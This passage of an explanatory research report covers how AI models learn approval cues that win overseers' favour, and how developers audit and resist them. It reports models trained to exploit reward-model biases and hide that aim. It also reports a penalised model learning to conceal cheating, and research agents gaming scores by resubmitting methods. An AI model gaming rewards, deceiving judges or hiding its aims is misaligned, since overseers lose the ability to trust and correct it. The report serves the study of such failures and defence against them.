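Overseers' preference for a cue does more harm if training makes the cue more common or more effective. To check for this, developers can save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and give each the same questions with known answers. Overseers then accept or reject each response without seeing the answer key or knowing which checkpoint wrote it.

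The table shows two invented training runs. In both, the overseers accept 80 per cent of right answers throughout.

| Checkpoint | Approval in both runs | Run A: correct | Run A: false positive rate | Run B: correct | Run B: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Middle | 60% | 60% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| End | 65% | 70% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

Approval can rise by the same amount in two training runs even if the model in run A is getting better at the task and the model in run B is only getting better at passing off wrong answers as right. A developer who tracked only approval couldn't tell the runs apart. Wen and colleagues found something like run B when they compared models before and after RLHF. Checking the answers for correctness at several points in training would distinguish the runs and show roughly when the problem began, so developers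 could go back to an earlier checkpoint.

Approval that rises while correctness doesn't is the warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the model has learned a cue. If overseers accept more right answers but no more wrong ones, the model may just be explaining itself more clearly. A rise in the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that overseers accept, is more worrying. With 500 wrong answers at each checkpoint, a rise from 30 to 40 per cent is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance.

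As a model improves, the questions it still gets wrong tend to be harder, so evaluators should compare false positive rates only on questions the model got wrong at both checkpoints, as Wen and colleagues did.

This kind of audit can detect the effect of a cue that nobody has identified, but it can't reveal what the cue is. It also misses cues that work only where there is no answer key, such as flattery in advice about a relationship. And it would probably miss a model that misleads only a few susceptible users, unless the overseers included people like them.

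### Looking for cues nobody has named

Wang and colleagues automated the search for unknown cues. A language model reads a set of answers with their reward-model scores and suggests features that might explain the high scores. Other models edit each feature into or out of answers, as in a matched-pair test. The program keeps features that raise the reward-model score but make answers worse according to a separate AI judge, then generates and tests variations on them.

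The strangest cue the program found in Skywork-V2-8B was triple spaces between words. One sampled answer happened to contain a typo, so the program first tried typos and then repeated words, both of which lowered the score. It then tried extra spaces, which raised the score. The effect appeared mainly on conversational questions. Like the white bands on the gull chicks' rod, triple spacing has no obvious connection with merit.

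The program also led the researchers to a more serious problem. When users asked about events that had never happened, the reward model scored answers with invented details 2.5 points higher on average. The AI judge chose those answers in only 16 per cent of pairs.

Wang and colleagues put 17 candidate cues through a final test, and the reward model clearly favored 10 that the judge clearly didn't. But the judge's rating doesn't prove that a feature is bad. One of the 10 was suggesting that a distressed believer in a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional, which could be good advice. The search will also miss any cue that the judge favors as much as the reward model does. It would miss many rare cues too. When the researchers planted known biases, the program was most likely to suggest the right feature if many of the sampled answers had it and many didn't.

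Suggestions from a language model need testing because many are wrong, and a wrong one can still sound convincing. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained models to explain why a reward model preferred one answer to another. They tested each explanation by adding the feature it named to the losing answer, which should raise its score, and removing that feature from the winning answer, which should lower that answer's score. Even after the models were trained on the results of such tests, only 38 to 48 per cent of their explanations passed both.

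Other researchers look for patterns in people's choices. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks complicated data down into a few features people can often describe. They applied it to the differences between pairs of answers in seven collections of human ratings and calculated which features predicted the raters' choices, after allowing for the answers' length. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), markdown raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing a request lowered it by 31. In another collection, mentioning sustainability lowered the chance by 34 points, apparently because it had little to do with what users had asked.

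These features only correlate with the raters' choices, so evaluators would still need matched pairs to show that the features influence those choices. The method also can't find a cue that both answers in every pair share equally, such as the same degree of flattery, because the votes then contain no information about it. It may also overlook raters who fall for confident mistakes. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their numerical summaries of text probably don't capture whether an answer is correct.

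*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* describes OpenAI researchers' method for turning a reward model's preferences into written marking criteria. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write sets of criteria, gave each set to an AI judge, and rewarded the sets that led the judge to make the same choices as the reward model. In one of the best sets for a reward model trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, concrete output such as code or lists was "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". The set also favoured a confident tone and accepting the user's premise. For a reward model that scored web pages, the criteria put appearance ahead of function, and that model did prefer a better-looking page with broken buttons.

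Written criteria are easy for developers to read and argue about, but they are incomplete. The judge matched about 76 per cent of the choices made by the reward model based on ordinary users. A general set of criteria could easily leave out something as odd as triple spacing, and Sodhi and colleagues say a single set may be too coarse when preferences vary between tasks.

A search for superficial cues that finds none is hard to interpret. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that rediscovered the importance of length and formatting in a set of human preferences without being told to look for them. On one part of the data, none of its 95 candidate features passed the tests. That part may have contained no superficial cues, or only cues the program couldn't describe.

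### Auditing a model that hides its aim

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover that a model was exploiting its judge. Researchers taught a model about 52 invented biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. They trained the model to exploit these biases and hide this, then had four teams investigate it. Three teams worked out the hidden aim, with help from searches of the training data and from sparse autoencoders, which were used to examine the model's internal activity.

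Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 and released it so that others could test their methods. They trained it first on made-up documents about the biases, then on pairs of answers in which one exploited more of the biases than the other. In one conversation the model wrote that July has "31.0 days", because one supposed bias favoured unnecessary decimal places. They measured how often it exploited the biases at each stage of training, and the rate rose even for five biases that they had left out of the training pairs. The model had therefore learned something more general than a list of habits.

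Before the model was trained to conceal its aim, the aim was easy to find. The model's answers to another AI system's questions often explained that it was following biases in reward models. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation, or complete a passage about an assistant that behaved strangely, also often revealed the aim. After the training, all three methods failed almost completely, although the model still exploited the biases as much as before. In Anthropic's original model, writing the user's side had still revealed something about the biases in 1.2 per cent of attempts, and completing a passage had done so in 11.4 per cent.

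A sparse autoencoder was more promising. With it, Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature of the model's internal activity that appeared when the model quoted a country's population in brackets, recommended a film or urged people to vote, each of which exploited a different bias. It also appeared when the model read the documents describing the biases. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and in the original Llama model the feature mostly responded to chemistry and other technical subjects. They say they don't know whether it would have helped a team that didn't know what to look for.

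*Diff Mining* (2026) describes another approach, which compares a model's word predictions before and after training and lists the words that stand out. For an auditing-game model, the list included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in one of the model's biases. It also included "AI", which points to what all the biases have in common. Auditors need a copy of the earlier model to make the comparison. The method also seems likely to miss cues that don't depend on particular words, such as leaving out a caveat or putting the strongest evidence first.

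The auditing game may also make the task look easier than it would be in practice. Its model was trained on descriptions of the biases, so it could describe them when questioned, and the descriptions linked its different habits in a way that a sparse autoencoder could detect. A model that picks up a cue through ordinary training on approval may not have learned any description of it. Wen and colleagues' probe failed on a model of this kind. For such cues, auditors may learn more by testing what the judge rewards than by questioning the model about its goals.

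## How can overseers resist approval cues?

Once evaluators have found an approval cue, they can hide it from the judge, give the judge better evidence of merit, change the reward or choose a different judge. Superb fairy-wrens may recognise their chicks by a call that a cuckoo has too little time to learn. The closest equivalent for an AI overseer is evidence that a model can't easily fake, such as the result of a test it hasn't seen. Often no such evidence exists, so overseers have to rely on weaker defences.

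### Hiding the cue

Hiding works best for cues that aren't part of the answer, such as a label naming its author. Haverals and Martin tried a more flattering label, "written by an award-winning AI", but the language models were still about as biased against AI authorship. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that AI judges ranked answers labelled as an expert's highest, followed by those labelled as an ordinary person's, a language model's and an unknown source's. The judges also preferred answers dated 2025 to answers dated 1950. On one test, swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 per cent.

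Removing a label that says an expert wrote an answer can lose information, since an expert's answer is more likely to be right. But it loses little if the judge's task is to assess the text itself. Similarly, people who train a robot could judge it from recordings that leave out its face.

Style is harder to hide because hiding it means rewriting the answer. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a language model rewrote two models' answers in the same humorous style to test whether AI judges would still favour their own. A measure of this self-preference fell from 8.4 to 5.9 per cent for a small Qwen model and from 2.0 to 1.2 per cent for a larger one. The remaining preference may come from the content. Rewriting can also change how certain an answer sounds. A program can remove markdown without changing the words, although the reader may then lose a useful numbered list.

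An AI judge can also compare the answers in both orders, score them against fixed criteria and write out its reasoning. Soumik found that this combination raised agreement with human votes by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were smaller and not statistically significant. The voters may have responded to approval cues too, so closer agreement with them doesn't prove that a judge recognises merit better.

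Overseers can also judge an answer one claim at a time, so that a fluent opening can't make a later claim more believable. This should help against confident wording, but it can miss what an answer leaves out. For example, Wen and colleagues' model learned to quote selectively, and each of its quotations could pass such a check.

### Giving the judge more evidence

AI can help people check an answer, but some kinds of help make them less careful. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Skilled raters had already marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. For each one, an AI checker searched the web, picked out evidence and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed.

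The AI checker was more accurate than people overall. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or lower, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, while a majority vote of several people was right 71.3 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore gave those sentences to people and kept the checker's verdict on the rest.

| Who judged | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
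| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The best combination made about 30 per cent fewer errors than the AI alone. The researchers chose the 62 per cent cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

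People shown only the search results and quotations were more accurate than unaided people when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3 against 71.3 per cent) and no less accurate when it was wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were more accurate still when the verdict was right (84 to 86 per cent), but less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

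The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, people from the same pool were 82.7 per cent accurate without help, up from 75.1, a gain at least as large as the one the assistant had produced earlier. The evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the uncertain cases, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it.

Assistance has worked in a more specialised task. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for checking the paperwork in cases that courts decide without hearing from the defendant. With its help, people's precision (the share of their findings that were correct) held steady or rose for all seven legal requirements, and their recall (the share of relevant cases they found) did so for six.

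### Critiques and debate

A second model can criticise an answer before the judge decides. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having models debate in front of a judge. In early studies, debate helped when judges couldn't see the text under discussion, but helped less or not at all when they could. Other studies found that models' critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the models sometimes invented flaws.

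*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual puzzles with known answers. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In a comparison condition, the judge heard only the first model defending its answer.

Debate improved judgement in three of five pairings of models, lowering the false positive rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points while hardly changing how often the judge rejected correct answers. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. This may explain why debate didn't help in those two, but five pairings are too few to be sure.

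Removing the rebuttals didn't reduce the benefit, so a single critique may be enough. It should also be easier to check, since the judge can run a program on the input the critic says will break it.

Critiques can influence judges in ways that look like an improvement. In a very small study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 after reading the same AI-written critique. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The people who read the critique agreed more closely, but perhaps only because they had all read the same selection of problems. A developer who measured quality by agreement between raters could mistake this for better judgement.

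People may also find it hard to set aside an answer once they have seen it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of attempts to help people judge an AI they know is usually right, and concludes that helping them is difficult. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to make their own decision first.

### Does it help to warn judges?

Warnings have done little to help people resist approval cues. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real conflict. The researchers had told the chatbot to take the user's side. Some people saw a banner warning that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Others saw a version that added that this could harm their relationships and wellbeing.

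Both warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But they did not significantly reduce people's belief that they were in the right or increase their willingness to repair the relationship. A small benefit is still possible. The results can't rule out a reduction of about 0.2 standard deviations in that belief, and the researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would matter.

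Jain and colleagues also warned their raters in several places that the AI's evidence and verdicts could be misleading, but the raters still relied on them too much.

AI judges respond better to warnings, at least for some cues. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three models pairs of answers in which the wrong answer had a misleading advantage, such as an invented citation. They compared ordinary instructions, a warning that named the bias, and a second pass in which the judge criticised and then reconsidered its own verdict. The table shows how often Gemma 4, which had the most trouble with invented citations, chose the right answer.

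| Misleading cue | Ordinary instructions | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Confident wording | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| Formatting | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |
| Length | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |

The warning also raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on invented authority from 78.8 to 90.6 per cent, but it did little or nothing for any of the models on length and formatting. Self-critique helped more consistently, improving results for 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias. It did less well on invented authority, where Claude often recognised that a citation was fake and the claim false, yet still concluded that its original verdict was unbiased.

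A warning probably also makes judges reject some good answers with real citations, but these tests can't show whether it does. Invented authority, confident wording and elaborate formatting always appeared on the wrong answer, so a judge that became suspicious of every citation would have scored well. To detect the problem, researchers would have to put real citations on right answers too.

### Changing the reward

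Developers can also try to remove a cue from the reward. Early methods subtracted points for length or trained a reward model to score length and quality separately. Newer ones try to remove several biases at once. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) added a meaningless cue to the start of answers in the training data. A standard reward model's performance fell by 11.4 points. A model designed to separate relevant from irrelevant features lost much less, and its scores hardly changed with answer length.

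This is useful evidence about the reward model, but developers need to know what happens to a language model trained on it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 with and without a penalty for length. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Without the penalty, the same training barely changed confidence or accuracy. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change either way, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have called the penalty a success.

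This may be partly because hedging makes answers longer. The strongest penalty took away 8 points per 100 tokens, so ten tokens of hedging lowered the score by 0.8 points. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out what was true, so overconfidence may not have been the only reason for its mistakes.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, offer a way to predict such side effects. Their rule is:

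**change in a feature ≈ κ × covariance between the feature and the change in score**

The constant κ depends on the training. The covariance is positive if, among answers to the same question, those with more of the feature tend to gain more from the edit. Before training anything, a developer can calculate the covariance by scoring a sample of answers with the old and new reward models. For example, if hedged answers tend to be longer, the rule predicts that a length penalty will reduce hedging.

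The researchers tested the rule by changing how much a reward model valued headings, lists, closing summaries and links to resources. The rule correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which its forecast was consistent. But they had to leave out two of their eight edited reward models, which valued summaries more and headings less, because training on them produced extremely long answers, up to 48 per cent of which reached the length limit.

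They also found that a short trial run can mislead. After 30 training steps, the rule ranked the edits almost perfectly by how far the reward model's scores would exceed those of stronger judges. By step 200, the order had reversed for the experimental edits, although it held for three real upgrades.

### A defence can select for better cues

By rejecting cuckoo chicks that look wrong, host birds select for chicks that resemble their own. A reward that penalises one cue could similarly favour answers that win approval through another. Lamparth and colleagues' experiment is fairly direct evidence that this happens in AI training, although the other cue in their case, stated confidence, is a familiar one rather than a new one that evolved to evade the penalty.

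Other experiments come closer to mimicry. In Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, filtering the training data stopped the model from lying but led it to use a subtler tactic. Wang, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and others, in which a model penalised when its cheating was detected could learn to hide it.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a fix that removes a bias from one that moves it elsewhere. This holds even if the test includes every answer's true merit, because the trained model may write answers unlike any in the set. Developers therefore have to train a model on the corrected reward, or at least use that reward to choose among many new answers, and then measure both the merit of the resulting answers and several other cues. The researchers reviewed 30 published methods and found none for which all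 of this evidence had been reported.

A defence is harder to exploit if some of the tests are kept out of training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used this approach in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, where AI agents worked to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. One was sycophancy, which here meant giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For up to 48 hours, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each method for about 30 minutes on one processor.

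The agents saw their scores on several benchmarks but never saw the test questions. The researchers rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They then tested the leading methods on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about and in open-ended conversations.

To reduce sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods trained the model, Qwen3.5-2B, on its own non-sycophantic answers. In two comparison runs, the full system closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the best methods also improved results on the hidden benchmark and on a larger model.

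The experiments showed signs of the problem that the hidden tests were meant to catch. Methods developed against a single benchmark didn't carry over to others. When the researchers made the agents propose more original methods for reducing sycophancy, the winning method scored at least as well on the benchmarks but did worse in open-ended conversations. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the attempts that involved cheating became a reported result. The researchers didn't test whether the improvements would last through further training on other objectives, such as users' approval.

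### Limiting how far a model is optimised

The usual RLHF penalty for moving away from the original model limits how much training can exploit a judge. It does not correct the judge's mistakes (*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026), and it also limits improvement. In the earlier simple model of approval, doubling the penalty halves the rise in both the cue and merit. Some developers now omit the penalty when training models to reason, because large changes can be useful there.

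One alternative is to periodically reset the reference point to the current model and measure further movement from there. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), this worked better than a fixed penalty or one that weakened on a schedule. Shapira and colleagues derive a narrower limit, which keeps the result as close as possible to ordinary RLHF without letting sycophancy rise above the original model's level. It would not remove any sycophancy the model had before training.

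Stopping training early can help, but developers can't tell from the judge's score when to stop. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that merit can begin to fall while that score is still rising. Developers need a separate measure of merit, but if they repeatedly use it to adjust the training, it gradually becomes another target.

Overseers can also give less weight to users' immediate reactions. In Meta's test, giving heart reactions a smaller weight did less damage to helpfulness. Removing this feedback might discard useful information. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found in an experiment that advice from a somewhat sycophantic model made people's decisions more accurate on average, and found little evidence that users' choices would favour more harmful sycophancy.

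### Stricter judging rejects more good work

A host bird that rejects suspicious eggs loses some of its own, and an overseer that rejects suspicious answers similarly loses some right ones. Suppose a stricter check cuts the share of wrong answers that an overseer accepts from 30 to 10 per cent, but raises the share of right answers it rejects from 5 to 15 per cent. If half of 1,000 answers are wrong, the check stops 100 more wrong answers and rejects 50 more right ones. If only 100 are wrong, it stops 20 more wrong answers and rejects 90 more right ones, so it is worth using only if accepting a wrong answer does at least four and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

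The same check can therefore become a worse choice as a model improves. Better evidence can avoid this trade-off. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, judges accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones.

Strictness can also change what a model learns. *RLNVR* (2025) penalised a model for repetition, lack of variety and several other faults at once. The combined penalties outweighed the rewards for good answers, and the model learned to play safe by copying simple text from its instructions. The researchers cut the penalties by 60 to 75 per cent to restore the balance.

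### Can AI judges replace people?

An AI judge can check the same sentence 50 times without getting tired, but repetition only removes random mistakes. If the judge learned from people to prefer confident wording, it can make the same mistake every time. Combining several reward models has a similar limit. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) cites research in which this reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because the models often shared the same errors. A judge from the same family as the model it assesses may be particularly lenient. In the small peer-review study, the AI gave its own critique a score of 8 and found no faults in it.

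AI judges are also weak in some areas where answers are hard to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI judges could recognise promising AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test contained 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers strongly preferred one.

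The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and almost none of the models did clearly better than guessing. Human agreement was 83 per cent on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

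Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, scoring 69 per cent. When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each proposal addressed it. Closeness is a reasonable sign of quality, but a proposal that closely addresses the question can still be a poor use of a researcher's time.

The test measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which research will succeed. Their judgements did become more consistent after discussions, with estimated agreement rising from 53 to 68 per cent, though the later figure counts only judgements in which the experts felt strongly confident. Leaving out the harder cases probably explains some of the increase, but the discussions also exposed simple mistakes, such as misreading a proposal.
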